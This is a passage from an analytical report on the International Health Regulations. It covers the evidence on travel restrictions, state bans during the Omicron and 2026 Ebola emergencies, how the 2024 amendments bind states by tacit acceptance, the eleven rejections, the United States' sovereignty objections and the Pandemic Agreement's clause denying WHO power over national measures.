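However, this does not make all the restrictions lawful. Habibi and colleagues had a stronger case against governments that gave WHO no reasons for their measures, or that barred arrivals from China while admitting people from other countries with large outbreaks. A short ban in February is also easier to defend than one a government kept for a year without examining whether testing and quarantine would be enough.

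### Whether travel restrictions slow an epidemic

Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) modelled the first months of COVID-19 in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak*. They estimated that closing off Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, because many infected people had already left. The closure reduced cases reaching other countries by nearly 80 per cent until mid-February. But even a 90 per cent cut in travel to and from China would have had only a modest effect unless countries also reduced transmission at home.

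A year later, *International travel-related control measures to contain the COVID-19 pandemic* (Burns, Movsisyan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies. Most found some benefit from restricting travel, but the size of the benefit varied widely and the reviewers had little confidence in the results. Only 13 studies observed real events, while the other 49 were models, whose results depend on their assumptions.

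New Zealand's experience gives some support to closing borders. It shut out most foreigners in March 2020, eliminated the virus within its territory and had very few deaths before vaccines arrived. But it is a remote island state that combined the closure with a strict lockdown and compulsory quarantine for returning citizens. Few countries could match all of that, and a country where the virus is already spreading gains little by keeping out a few more cases.

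The results for COVID-19 do not apply to every disease. Ebola spreads through contact with body fluids, and people are not normally infectious until they have symptoms, so health workers have a better chance of finding patients and tracing their contacts. In *Assessment of the potential for international dissemination of Ebola virus via commercial air travel*, Bogoch, Creatore and colleagues (2015) modelled air travel during the West African epidemic and projected that about three infected travellers a month would fly out of the three worst-affected countries. They found that screening passengers on departure would be more efficient than screening them on arrival. But screening cannot detect infected people who still feel well, so it has to be combined with monitoring after arrival.

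### Omicron and the cost of reporting

On 25 November 2021, scientists in South Africa announced a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, which WHO named Omicron the next day. By then Britain had suspended flights from six southern African countries. By 28 November, WHO had counted 56 countries with travel measures aimed at the variant. The United States barred most foreigners arriving from eight countries in the region, although only two of them, South Africa and Botswana, had reported cases.

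Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement. Several European countries also confirmed cases within days, but the United States did not extend its travel ban to them. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in genetic sequencing. It had a good case, since the bans mostly targeted the place where scientists first identified the variant rather than everywhere it was already circulating.

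Such bans weaken the incentive to report outbreaks. A government that announces an outbreak can lose flights, tourists and export orders within days, while help from abroad is uncertain and may take weeks. If it says nothing, the outbreak may fade before anyone notices. WHO's use of unofficial reports makes an outbreak harder to hide, as in Wuhan. But WHO's advice against excessive bans cannot protect a government that reports an outbreak if other states ignore that advice.

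It is hard to prove that bans lead governments to conceal outbreaks, since successful concealment leaves no record. South Africa kept publishing its data after the restrictions began. Yet most focal points surveyed by Packer and colleagues admitted that worry about how WHO would use their information could affect when they shared it. A less obvious danger is that a poor country may decide not to pay for laboratories that find variants early if the main result is that other countries impose bans on it.

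### Restrictions during the Ebola emergency of 2026

When WHO declared the Ebola emergency on 17 May 2026, it advised against closing borders or restricting travel and trade. Such measures are "usually implemented out of fear", according to the version of the advice that PAHO (2026) published for the Americas. They push people towards unmonitored border crossings, damage local economies and make it harder to move supplies and staff.

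WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) contains the formal recommendations of 22 May, which asked most of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Both were to screen everyone leaving through their airports, ports and land crossings, and to stop patients and their contacts from travelling abroad. WHO recommended that other states inform arriving travellers and prepare to treat cases. It did not recommend that they suspend flights or refuse entry, and it asked states to report any measure they took that affected international traffic.

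On 18 May, one day after the declaration, the United States began refusing entry to certain foreigners who had been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. AsiaOne's *Ebola travel restrictions 2026* (2026) lists this ban and the restrictions of several other countries. Jordan, Bahrain and Rwanda also refused entry to some travellers. Uganda, itself one of the two affected countries, suspended flights to and from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By late May, 11 countries had tightened their entry rules, according to WHO figures that Reuters reported and the Kazakh news site Мой ГОРОД repeated in *11 стран ужесточили въезд из-за вспышки Эболы*.

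The United States said that it needed time to assess the danger and plan its response. IBTimes UK's *Rare Ebola Strain Border Panic Triggers Swift US Travel Bans* (2026) quotes the order and reports that the government later extended it to permanent residents. WHO had accepted the argument for gaining time in principle in 2020, and it was plausible in the first weeks, when nobody knew how far the virus had spread.

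Canada stopped approving visas for people from the same three countries for 90 days and required anyone who had recently been there to isolate for 21 days. The Canadian Press' *WHO calls for travel restrictions on Ebola-affected countries to be lifted* (2026) reports that Canada, the United States and Mexico acknowledged that the risk at home was low and called their measures a precaution. Low risk does not by itself make a measure unlawful, because Article 43 lets a state seek more protection than WHO recommends. The more serious objection to the visa ban is that Canada already had a milder alternative in the isolation rule, whose 21 days match the period for which WHO wants health workers to monitor contacts. Canada could reply that some travellers would not comply, but it would have to explain why closer monitoring was not enough.

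At least three times in ten days, Tedros asked governments to reconsider their travel restrictions. On 30 May, at the centre of the outbreak, he warned that restrictions could discourage transparent reporting (Tasamba, 2026, *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*). On 3 June he said that blanket restrictions were disrupting supply chains and asked states to lift them, but Canadian ministers were unwilling to do so, according to The Canadian Press. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports that he repeated the request in Kampala on 8 June, arguing that Uganda was reporting openly and that the restrictions mainly hurt its economy.

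Uganda's outbreak ended in August after 20 people had fallen ill, but the restrictions stayed. On 11 October the United States extended its travel notice for Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and South Sudan by 30 days. Its reason, according to Sekyi (2026) in *US Extends Ebola Travel Notice for DRC, Uganda and South Sudan*, was that people were still crossing into Uganda by land from the DRC. In a recent case that supported this concern, a traveller had gone from the DRC to Uganda, flown from Kampala to Nairobi on 2 October, and died three days later.

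The same case shows a weakness of country-based restrictions. The notice left out Kenya, where the traveller had died, but covered South Sudan, which had not reported a case by late November. A rule covering anyone who had been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the previous 21 days would have included this traveller but not everyone from Uganda. Officials would still have had to find out about the earlier part of the journey, which is why WHO advises checking where travellers have been.

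In late November Canada extended its measures until 25 February 2027. HeadTopics' *Canada extends Ebola travel restrictions for 90 days* reports that foreigners who had been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the previous 21 days could not board a flight to Canada. Those who had been in Uganda or South Sudan could enter if they quarantined, but Canada kept visas suspended for people from all three countries. The same week, WHO updated its recommendations, advising other states to identify and assess travellers who might have been exposed, without interfering unnecessarily with flights, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

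### Why there is no penalty

WHO cannot fine a state that breaks Article 43, and no court has automatic jurisdiction over such a case. Under Article 56, states in a dispute must first try to settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means, and may then agree to refer it to the Director-General. Arbitration is binding, but only between states that have both accepted it. A government whose exports are banned could complain to the World Trade Organization, but the case would usually outlast the outbreak and would not help the country's travellers.

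Affected governments also have reasons not to press their legal claims. During an outbreak they need money, medicines and health workers, often from the same countries that are shutting out their citizens. WHO is in a similar position because it relies on those countries for much of its funding.

During the negotiations on the 2024 amendments, states considered a proposal to give WHO's objections more force. WHO could have recommended that a state change or lift a disproportionate measure, and the state would have had two weeks to comply. If the state asked for reconsideration, the Emergency Committee, normally an advisory body, would have made the final decision.

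The negotiators kept only a change to paragraph 7. A state affected by another country's measure can now request consultations through the Director-General, who may help the two sides reach a solution. The talks are confidential unless the states agree otherwise. The change was probably this small because a stronger rule would have restrained the governments writing it. Almost all of them had restricted travel in 2020, many believed that this had saved lives, and few would have wanted a committee in Geneva to be able to stop them next time.

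Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, say one of the gaps in the amendments is the lack of clearer rules on travel restrictions, because restrictions can delay both the reporting of outbreaks and the movement of health products. The amendments created a committee of States Parties to improve how countries carry out the Regulations, but its mandate requires it to work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way.

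Mediation could still help where the reasons for a ban no longer hold. Uganda, for example, could ask why an outbreak of 20 cases that ended in August still justifies suspending its citizens' visas in November. But Canada and the United States had both rejected the 2024 amendments by the time they took effect. Unless the two countries have since withdrawn their rejections, the Director-General's new role does not apply to them, and Uganda would have to raise the matter with each government directly under the 2005 text.

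## How amendments bind states that stay silent

Canada and the United States opted out of the 2024 amendments by writing to WHO before a deadline. The amendments bound the states that did not write, whether or not their parliaments had voted. This rule, called tacit acceptance, lets the Health Assembly change the law for nearly every country on the same day. Critics object that a government can commit its country by doing nothing.

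### From adoption to entry into force

WHO's Constitution gives the Assembly two ways to make binding law. Under Article 19, it can adopt a treaty, which binds a state only after that state has accepted it under its own constitution, often by a vote in parliament. *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Munoz Tellez, 2025) explains that the Pandemic Agreement is a treaty of this kind. Under Article 21, the Assembly can adopt regulations on a few technical subjects, and the International Health Regulations were made this way. Under Article 22, regulations bind every member state that does not reject them or make a reservation in time. A treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Assembly, while regulations need only a simple majority.

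Amendments to the Regulations follow the same procedure. Any State Party or the Director-General can propose one, and the Director-General must send the text to all states at least four months before the Assembly considers it. If the Assembly adopts the amendment, the Director-General notifies the states. Under Article 59, the period for objecting starts with that notification, not with the vote, and a late objection has no effect.

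States used to have 18 months to object to an amendment, and it took effect after 24. The 2022 amendments cut these periods to 10 and 12 months. The United States had proposed a much broader package in January 2022, but when the Assembly met that May, states could agree only on the shorter periods. They left everything else to the negotiations that produced the 2024 amendments.

The old periods still applied to the 2022 amendments themselves. States had until 1 December 2023 to object, according to WHO's notification, which the Government of Canada has published. The shorter periods took effect on 31 May 2024, one day before the Assembly adopted the next set of amendments.

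| Step | 2022 amendments | 2024 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly adopts | 28 May 2022 | 1 June 2024 |
| Director-General notifies states | 31 May 2022 | 19 September 2024 |
| Period for objecting ends | 1 December 2023 | 19 July 2025 |
| Amendments take effect | 31 May 2024 | 19 September 2025 |

Under the old periods, the 2024 amendments would have taken effect a year later, on 19 September 2026.

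The Director-General has some control over the timetable, because it doesn't start until the notification goes out. That took three days in 2022 but 110 days in 2024, although the Assembly's resolution, as WHO published it, asked for "prompt notification". The delay gave governments more than thirteen months to consider the adopted text instead of ten. Even so, when the amendments took effect, WHO had still not published corrected versions of the Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish texts, which have the same legal force as the English.

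### Rejections, reservations and delays

A state that rejects an amendment is not bound by any part of it. The state does not have to give a reason, and other states cannot challenge the decision. It can withdraw the rejection at any time, and the amendment then usually binds it from the day WHO receives the withdrawal letter. But a WHO member that misses the deadline for rejecting an amendment has no procedure for doing so later, so a new government is bound by any amendment its predecessor did not reject in time.

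Under Article 62, a reservation must be compatible with the object and purpose of the Regulations. The Director-General sends it to the other states, which have three months to object. If fewer than a third object, the reservation stands. With 197 States Parties, 66 would have to object for the matter to go further.

The Director-General would then invite the state to withdraw its reservation within three months. If the state refused, it could ask for the Review Committee's opinion, and the Assembly would decide by majority vote whether the reservation was incompatible with the Regulations. A state that lost the vote would stay outside the whole amendment until it withdrew the reservation, just as if it had rejected the amendment. Other states therefore cannot force the amendment on it by denying it an exception.

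Switzerland and the Holy See made reservations to the 2024 amendments. Switzerland's reservation concerns the provisions on misinformation. The Holy See, which is not a WHO member, reserved the right to decide case by case whether to follow the new financial mechanism. It also refused to let the Assembly handle its disputes with WHO over the amendments.

A government that accepts an amendment but needs time to change its own laws can declare this before the objection period ends. It then has up to a year after the amendment takes effect to finish the changes. Croatia, Cyprus, France, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and South Africa used this option, which gave them until 19 September 2026. The extra time covers only domestic laws and procedures, and the amendment still takes effect on the normal date. Croatia wrote that it was postponing application of the amendments, which goes further than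 Article 59 allows.

### The eleven rejections

WHO had received eleven rejections of the 2024 amendments by 19 July 2025, ten of them in the last 16 days.

| State | Letter received | Awaiting approval at home? | Reason given in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 21 February 2025 | Yes | Could not meet constitutional requirements in time |
| Canada | 8 July 2025 | Yes | Needed time to finish its treaty procedure |
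| Czech Republic | 14 July 2025 | Yes | Could not meet constitutional requirements in time |
| Germany | 14 July 2025 | Yes | Legislation still under way |
| Philippines | 15 July 2025 | Yes | Had to complete domestic legal requirements first |
| Austria | 17 July 2025 | Yes | Parliament had yet to approve |
| Brazil | 19 July 2025 | Yes | Congress had to approve |
| Israel | 4 July 2025 | No | "Continuation of the current circumstances" |
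| United States | 17 July 2025 | No | None |
| Argentina | 18 July 2025 | No | A review of legal, institutional and budgetary implications |
| Italy | 18 July 2025 | No | None |

Most of the rejection letters from the seven states awaiting approval were favourable to the amendments. The Philippines welcomed them and was already taking steps to carry them out. Brazil promised to seek prompt approval from Congress, and Germany expressed great regret at its rejection. These governments rejected the amendments because the procedure gives states no way to indicate that they will probably accept later. The Czech government was less committed, writing only that it "may" withdraw its rejection once it had met the constitutional requirements.

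The other four did not promise to reconsider, although Israel noted that it had the right to. The Trump administration publicly cited American sovereignty as its reason, according to The Brussels Times' *USA rejects WHO amendments to combat pandemics*.

### Withdrawals and later deadlines

Germany has evidently withdrawn its rejection of the amendments. On 6 November 2025 the Bundestag passed a law approving them, the *Gesetz zu den Änderungen vom 1. Juni 2024 der Internationalen Gesundheitsvorschriften (2005)* (2025), which also needed the consent of the upper house, the Bundesrat. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026), dated 20 July, lists the EU members that had rejected the amendments. A year after the deadline, the list still includes Austria, the Czech Republic, Italy and the Netherlands, but not Germany.

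Slovakia is also new to the Commission's list. Like Iran, the Netherlands and New Zealand, it had rejected the 2022 amendments, so the old periods still applied to it. It had until 19 March 2026 to object to the 2024 amendments, eight months longer than most states.

In November 2023, Slovakia's health minister wrote that some of the proposals then under negotiation would conflict with the country's constitution and sovereignty, and that it needed the longer period to examine the result. Slovakia then used that period to reject the amendments. Iran gave no reason for rejecting the 2022 changes, while New Zealand said it needed more time to consider them. Unless Iran and New Zealand also objected to the 2024 amendments by March 2026, those amendments have bound them since 19 September 2026.

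More states have rejected amendments as the amendments have become more ambitious. In 2014 the Assembly made a technical change to the rules on yellow fever vaccination, and it took effect for every State Party. Four states rejected the 2022 amendments, and at least twelve, counting Germany, have rejected those of 2024.

### Several versions in force at once

As a result, states are bound by different versions of the Regulations:

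- The Netherlands and Slovakia have the 2005 text with only the yellow fever change.
- States that rejected only the 2024 amendments, such as the United States, have that text with the shorter periods for future amendments.
- Most states have the full text with all the amendments.
- Iran and New Zealand, if they did not object, have the 2024 amendments but still the longer periods.

WHO's current edition needs an appendix to show which text applies to each state.

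If the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency, the United States could argue that the declaration has no legal effect on it, because it has not accepted this level of alert. But every pandemic emergency is also a PHEIC, so the United States' existing duties would still apply. It would avoid only the new ones, such as supporting WHO's work on access to vaccines and medicines.

WHO also has to treat states differently depending on which text binds them. When a country with an outbreak turns down WHO's help, WHO "should" share information about the outbreak with other states under the amended text, but only "may" do so under the 2005 text. WHO can comply with both texts by sharing the information in every case, but a government bound by the 2005 text could complain that WHO had a choice.

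When an amendment binds one state but not another, the usual rule in treaty law is that the version binding both governs their relations. If that rule applies to the Regulations, a state cannot rely on an amendment in a dispute with a country that rejected it. This matters most in disputes over travel restrictions.

The differences will also affect future amendments. The next one will take effect after 12 months for most states but after 24 for states that still have the old periods. If it revises an article added in 2024, there will be no text to change for states that rejected that article.

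The system has kept working despite this. The main duties, such as reporting an event within 24 hours, are the same for everyone, and seven of the eleven original rejections were meant to be temporary. The greater danger is that each round of amendments will add more versions of the rules, until officials in an outbreak have to check an appendix to learn what another country is obliged to do.

### The new implementation committee

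The 2024 amendments created a committee of States Parties under a new Article 54 bis. Previously, all the parties met only in the Assembly, which had a few hours a year for the subject. The United States and the European Union wanted a body that would examine whether states complied. African states proposed a more political forum, and the compromise was closer to the African proposal.

The committee had to adopt three sets of rules by consensus at its first meeting, held in Geneva from 31 August to 2 September 2026. These were for the committee itself, a subcommittee that would give it technical advice, and the Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which is supposed to help countries find money for their core capacities. According to the European Commission, no drafts were available on 20 July, six weeks before the meeting.

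Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO*, an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, object that the committee's draft rules, which states eventually received, list what states should discuss, from border measures to financing, but do not mention oversight of WHO. The amended Regulations give WHO several duties, including publishing assessments of whether countries can obtain and afford the medical products they need. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar write that WHO had published no such information for the 2026 Ebola emergency.

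The omission is less serious than they suggest, since the draft says that the committee's work is not limited to the topics listed. Their objection to the subcommittee is stronger. The committee's chair and vice-chair would choose the subcommittee's members from WHO's existing rosters and advisory groups, with the WHO secretariat's help. Other states could nominate people for the roster but would not choose among them. If the committee ever examined WHO's performance, it would rely on advisers whom WHO had helped to select.

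It is also unclear who may attend. Article 54 bis opens the committee to all States Parties, but a state that rejected the amendments has rejected that article too. On the most natural reading, only states bound by the article have a seat. The European Commission seems to have expected some absences, because it proposed that the EU members "that are represented" on the committee speak for the Union. If so, Austria and the Netherlands, which intend to join the committee, would miss its early decisions.

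The Commission argues that those decisions may affect how states interpret and apply the Regulations. If so, the committee could change what the rules mean in practice without an amendment, and states would have no formal chance to opt out.

### Whether silence bypasses parliaments

Critics of tacit acceptance say it transfers a decision from parliaments to governments. A country stays outside a treaty if its government does nothing, so a government that wants to join has to persuade parliament to approve it. An amendment to the Regulations binds the country unless the government acts. A parliament that opposes the amendment cannot write to WHO itself, and has to make its government do so before the deadline.

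The timing adds to the problem, because delegates were still negotiating the 2024 text during the Assembly that adopted it. The four-month rule is meant to give everyone a chance to study a proposal before the vote, and Slovakia had already complained that the negotiators were seeking an exemption from it. This matters less because states could object for more than a year after the vote, so parliaments still had time to read the adopted text, though they could not change it.

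Defenders reply that a government can opt out with a single letter, and that eleven did. Their best example is Germany, whose constitution requires a law to approve such amendments, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*. Beate Sibylle Pfeil, a lawyer critical of the amendments, points out in her submission to the parliamentary hearing (Pfeil, 2025) that this approval would have come too late if the government had stayed silent. She cites the parliament's research service, which reported that most constitutional scholars consider approval after the fact impossible. The government rejected the amendments, and the Bundestag's health committee invited Pfeil and other experts to give their views before the vote.

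But Germany's parliament had this protection because of the German constitution, not the Regulations. Hungary and Latvia told WHO in July 2025 that their legislatures could not make the necessary changes by September. They asked for more time instead of rejecting the amendments, so they became bound first, and their legislatures then had to adapt national law to duties already in force. A parliament in that position can still refuse to change the law, but its country would then be in breach of the Regulations.

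A government that stays silent may also not have studied the amendments it is accepting, and the same can be true of one that accepts them explicitly. Algeria, for example, wrote to WHO in July 2025 to support the amendments fully, and welcomed the creation of an early warning mechanism for use before a PHEIC. This sounds like the early action alert that the negotiators had rejected.

Tacit acceptance achieves much wider participation than a treaty. The 2024 amendments took effect for about 180 states less than 16 months after the Assembly adopted them. WHO's tobacco treaty, adopted in May 2003, took 21 months to come into force and at first bound only the few dozen states that had ratified it. The Pandemic Agreement is taking even longer, though because of a dispute over its missing annex rather than the need to ratify. Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness*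 reports that the Assembly is expected to consider the annex only in May 2027, two years after adopting the main text.

On balance, the opt-out protects states from being bound unwillingly, but it protects governments better than parliaments. The shorter objection period made this worse. Under the old rules, Germany could have objected until 19 March 2026, four months after the Bundestag's vote, and might never have had to reject amendments it supported. More time would not have helped everyone, since the Dutch government had that later deadline and still expected to miss it. National law is a more reliable solution. If a constitution requires parliament's approval, as Germany's does, the government has to reject any amendment that parliament has not approved in time, and can withdraw the rejection after the vote.

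## Sovereignty objections and the United States' rejection of the 2024 amendments

The United States started the process that produced the amendments it later rejected. In January 2022 the Biden administration proposed changes to the Regulations, which WHO sent to every State Party on the 20th. The administration opposed the separate pandemic treaty that other governments were promoting and preferred to amend the existing rules.

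The amendments the United States proposed, which appear in WHO's *Proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023), would have made WHO stronger. Each state's core capacities would have faced periodic review, and WHO would have written early warning criteria for events of unknown cause and sent its risk assessment to all states. The amendments would also have deleted the rule in Article 9 that WHO must consult a government before acting on unofficial reports about its territory. Without that rule, WHO could have warned other states about Wuhan without first asking China to confirm the news.

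In May 2022 the Assembly adopted only the shorter deadlines for objecting to amendments, but it opened the Regulations to further proposals. WHO's text of the resolution records an understanding that this "would not lead to reopening the entire instrument for renegotiation". Sixteen states, some on behalf of whole regions, then submitted more than 300 amendments. Opinio Juris' *The Proposed Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2023) points out that some contradicted each other. Many came from developing countries that wanted fairer access to vaccines and medicines. Third World Network's *The Road to IHR Reform* records that the African states had called for amendments on such access before the formal process began.

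WHO collated the proposals in November 2022. Its *Article-by-Article Compilation of Proposed Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* left out the names of the states that had submitted them, as the member states had agreed. Readers could see that some proposals would have made WHO's advice compulsory, but not which governments had written them. This probably helped spread the belief that WHO itself was seeking that power.

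### Proposals to make WHO's advice binding

Several proposals would have limited how far governments could decide for themselves.

| Article | Proposer | Proposed change | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two submissions, published without names | Delete "non-binding" from the definitions of temporary and standing recommendations | Both definitions still read "non-binding advice" |
| 2 | Published without a name | Extend the scope to "all risks with a potential to impact public health" | The scope is still "public health risk" |
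| 7 | European Union | Make states hand over samples and genetic material within a set number of hours | Article 7 unchanged |
| 13 | India | Give states 48 hours to accept or refuse WHO's help, with reasons for a refusal | Not adopted |
| New 13A | Published without a name | Have states undertake to follow WHO's recommendations during a PHEIC | Not adopted |
| 42 | Malaysia | Make all states carry out recommendations "without delay" | Article 42 unchanged |

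The Review Committee that advised on the proposals opposed making recommendations binding (WHO, *Reference document*, 2023). It thought that deleting "non-binding" would change nothing by itself, because a recommendation would still be only advice. But it warned that, combined with the proposals for other articles, the deletion could look like an attempt to make the advice compulsory. Compulsory advice would require states to rethink how WHO adopts recommendations, and the committee suspected that recommendations work better in an emergency if states can depart from them.

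Malaysia proposed the most direct wording for Article 42. It explicitly covered recommendations and would also have required governments to make private companies and other non-state actors comply. Malaysia explained that the existing article did not make clear who had to carry out health measures.

Malaysia's other proposals suggest that its submission was aimed more at vaccine supplies than at lockdowns. It wanted temporary and standing recommendations to include a mechanism for allocating medical products and know-how, and its version of Article 42 would have obliged rich countries to follow WHO's allocation. Malaysia even listed non-interference with states' sovereign rights among its principles for international assistance.

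### What states adopted

The negotiators kept only a fraction of the 300 proposals and none of the changes in the table. They also dropped the American plan to let WHO act on unofficial reports without consulting the state. Phelan and Gostin write that the talks were close to collapse before the Assembly adopted the amendments on its last day. (Gostin was a member of the Review Committee.)

Article 3(4) still recognises states' "sovereign right to legislate and to implement legislation" in pursuit of national health policies, as it did in the 2005 text. The next sentence says that states should uphold the purpose of the Regulations when they use this right. A government also cannot cite its own laws as an excuse for failing to report an outbreak. The article does protect a government's choice of how to treat its own population, such as whether to close schools or require masks, and no other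 article gives WHO control over these decisions.

### The American objections, argument by argument

The United States gave no reasons in its formal notice to WHO. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio explained the rejection in a joint statement on 18 July 2025, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published. Tedros replied that he regretted the decision, that the amendments were clear about states' sovereignty, and that WHO could not mandate lockdowns.

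Kennedy and Rubio were right that the final text of the amendments expands WHO's role in emergencies. The Director-General can now declare a pandemic emergency, and WHO has new duties to help countries obtain medical products. But these changes add little to what states must do.

They also complained that vague terms could turn the response towards "political issues like solidarity". Article 3 now requires states to promote equity and solidarity in applying the Regulations, and Article 1 defines neither word. The new principle creates no specific duty, so nobody could use it alone to demand a shipment of vaccines. But it could influence how states interpret other articles, so a government that dislikes open-ended commitments has some reason to object.

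The complaint about inadequate public input is partly right. WHO published the original proposals more than a year before the vote, so critics had plenty of time to criticize them. But delegates were still changing the text during the Assembly, and the public could not comment on the final version before states adopted it.

Kennedy and Rubio added that the amendments did too little to protect WHO from political influence and censorship, especially by China. This is a fair criticism of what the negotiators left out, since WHO still depends on a government's cooperation to investigate an outbreak. But stronger powers over China would also have applied to the United States, so demanding that WHO stand up to governments that hide outbreaks is hard to reconcile with objecting to almost any increase in its authority.

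The joint statement refers to "WHO directives". HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a press release from the same day, goes further and claims that the amended rules would let WHO "order global lockdowns" and travel restrictions in response to "potential public health risks". These objections fit only the early proposals, because the adopted text lets WHO recommend such measures but not order them.

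Malaysia's version of Article 42 would have been closer to what HHS claimed. The Regulations define a health measure broadly, as a procedure to prevent the spread of disease, so a binding recommendation might have covered restrictions on movement, though WHO could not have enforced it. The phrase about potential risks also resembles the rejected proposal for Article 2, which would have widened the scope of the Regulations. HHS was describing, with some exaggeration, proposals that states had dropped more than a year earlier.

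Kennedy and Rubio argued that the amendments compel countries to adopt digital health documents. Article 35 allows both digital and paper documents. The European Union's original proposal also allowed both, although it preferred digital forms for recording where travellers were going. Border officials may need some way to check digital certificates from other countries, but a government can keep issuing paper ones.

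In the press release, Senator Ron Johnson objected to WHO declaring public health emergencies in member states. The Director-General has had that power since the 2005 Regulations took effect, and rejecting the amendments does not remove it. Johnson added that a declaration could include school closures and vaccine mandates. Declarations have never given WHO the power to impose either.

The two secretaries also warned of threats to free speech, an objection that concerns the new wording on misinformation.

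### Argentina, Israel and Italy

The other three governments that rejected the amendments without promising to reconsider did not mention sovereignty in their letters to WHO. Argentina's public position, however, was closer to the American one. In February 2025, President Javier Milei's government had announced that Argentina would leave WHO, blaming the organization's handling of COVID-19 and saying it would not let an international body interfere in the country's sovereignty.

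9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations* reports that Italy, like the United States, had strong reservations about the amendments' content. Two months earlier, Italy had abstained in the vote on the Pandemic Agreement. Its health minister, Orazio Schillaci, said the abstention was a way to reaffirm states' sovereignty over public health. He probably objected to the amendments for a similar reason.

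Israel's reason is less clear. It cited "current circumstances" without explaining them, though it may have meant the wars it was fighting at the time. It also noted its right to accept the amendments later, "with or without reservations", which suggests that it did not object to the whole package on principle.

### The United States after leaving WHO

President Trump ordered the withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the United States treats it as complete since 22 January 2026. According to HHS's *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health and Human Services Kennedy* (2026), WHO had argued that it had not approved the withdrawal and that the United States owed it money. WHO's Constitution has no procedure for leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice if it paid what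 it owed for the current year. The dispute over money therefore affects whether the United States met its own conditions.

Leaving WHO probably did not release the United States from the Regulations. Phelan and Gostin treat WHO membership and participation in the Regulations as separate, and the Holy See participates without being a member. The American government seemed to agree in July 2025, when HHS warned that the amendments would become binding "regardless of our withdrawal from the WHO". On this reading, the United States must still follow the Regulations as they stood before the 2024 amendments.

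The Regulations do not clearly settle whether the United States' duties under them ended when it left WHO. A lawyer could argue that they did, because WHO's Constitution makes regulations binding on *members* and the United States accepted the Regulations as a member. But the Regulations refer throughout to States Parties, and nothing in them ends a state's participation automatically when it leaves WHO.

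If the United States is still a party to the Regulations, withdrawing from the WHO has weakened its sovereignty in one respect. The World Health Assembly can still amend the Regulations, but the United States no longer has a vote there. Future amendments would bind it unless it rejected each one in time. As a member, it could have tried to change them before the vote.

The United States would also still be required to report events to WHO and answer its questions. The January 2026 statement does not mention the Regulations or explain how the United States will report outbreaks. In it, the United States limits its contact with WHO to completing the withdrawal and protecting Americans' health, and promises to work directly with other countries. Notifying WHO of an outbreak could count as protecting Americans' health. Telling only other countries would not satisfy Article 6, which requires a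 report to WHO.

### Whether non-binding advice limits sovereignty

The strongest sovereignty argument is that a government can face consequences for ignoring WHO's advice even when it is legally free to do so. ASIL Insights (2024), from the American Society of International Law, describes WHO's recommendations as non-binding but also as a possible benchmark for national health measures. Opposition parties, courts and journalists can ask why a government did less than WHO advised. If it does more, Article 43 may require it to explain its measures to WHO.

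The record on travel gives little sign that this pressure is strong, since many states have imposed stricter restrictions than WHO advised in one emergency after another. But those governments wanted the restrictions, so the record tells us less about whether WHO's advice can push a government into measures it would rather avoid. A poor country that depends on WHO and foreign donors for vaccines and health workers would find it harder to refuse than the United States would.

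WHO's decisions can also have legal effects through other rules. For example, once the Pandemic Agreement is in force, a declaration by the Director-General will trigger some of its duties, but only for states that have joined it.

National law can create a similar link. Under a 2017 American quarantine rule, federal officials could detain someone who was infected but not yet infectious only if the disease would be likely to cause a public health emergency. The rule's definition of such an emergency included a PHEIC declared by WHO, so WHO's declaration could help to meet a condition for detaining a person in the United States. American officials still had to decide whether to detain anyone, and the disease had to be on a list set by the president.

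This is a real concern, but the American government wrote the rule and could remove its reference to WHO without changing any international agreement. Rejecting the 2024 amendments did not affect the rule, because the Director-General's power to declare a PHEIC comes from the 2005 text.

Another objection concerns the Assembly's power to make regulations. Phelan and Gostin argue that states endorsed a broad view of that power by adopting the amendments. They welcome this because it could let international law respond faster, but it can also worry defenders of sovereignty. The Regulations began as rules on quarantine and now cover financing and access to medical products. If states accept that the Assembly may regulate such subjects, it could add others by majority vote, and each government would be bound unless it opted out.

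The right to reject amendments answers much of the sovereignty objection, and the United States used it successfully. The right offers less protection to countries with few lawyers and officials to study a long technical text before the deadline. These countries would gain more from having more time to object than from another clause affirming their sovereignty.

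## The Pandemic Agreement's clause denying WHO power over national measures

The governments that negotiated the Pandemic Agreement faced the same fear that WHO would order lockdowns, and they included a clause denying WHO that power. The agreement (WHO, 2025) has 35 articles on preventing, preparing for and responding to pandemics. They cover surveillance, health workers, research, technology transfer, supply chains, finance and public communication.

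The treaty has no emergency declaration of its own. It repeats the Regulations' definitions of a PHEIC and a pandemic emergency and relies on the Director-General's decisions under them. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, for example, manufacturers in the treaty's pathogen-sharing system will have to give WHO rapid access to vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease. The target is 20 per cent of production, with at least 10 per cent donated and the rest at affordable prices.

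### The wording and its drafts

Under Article 22, paragraph 2, nothing in the treaty gives the WHO Secretariat, meaning the Director-General and the organisation's staff, "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a state's laws or policies. The treaty also gives them no authority to make states take specific actions, "such as ban or accept travellers, impose vaccination mandates" or "implement lockdowns".

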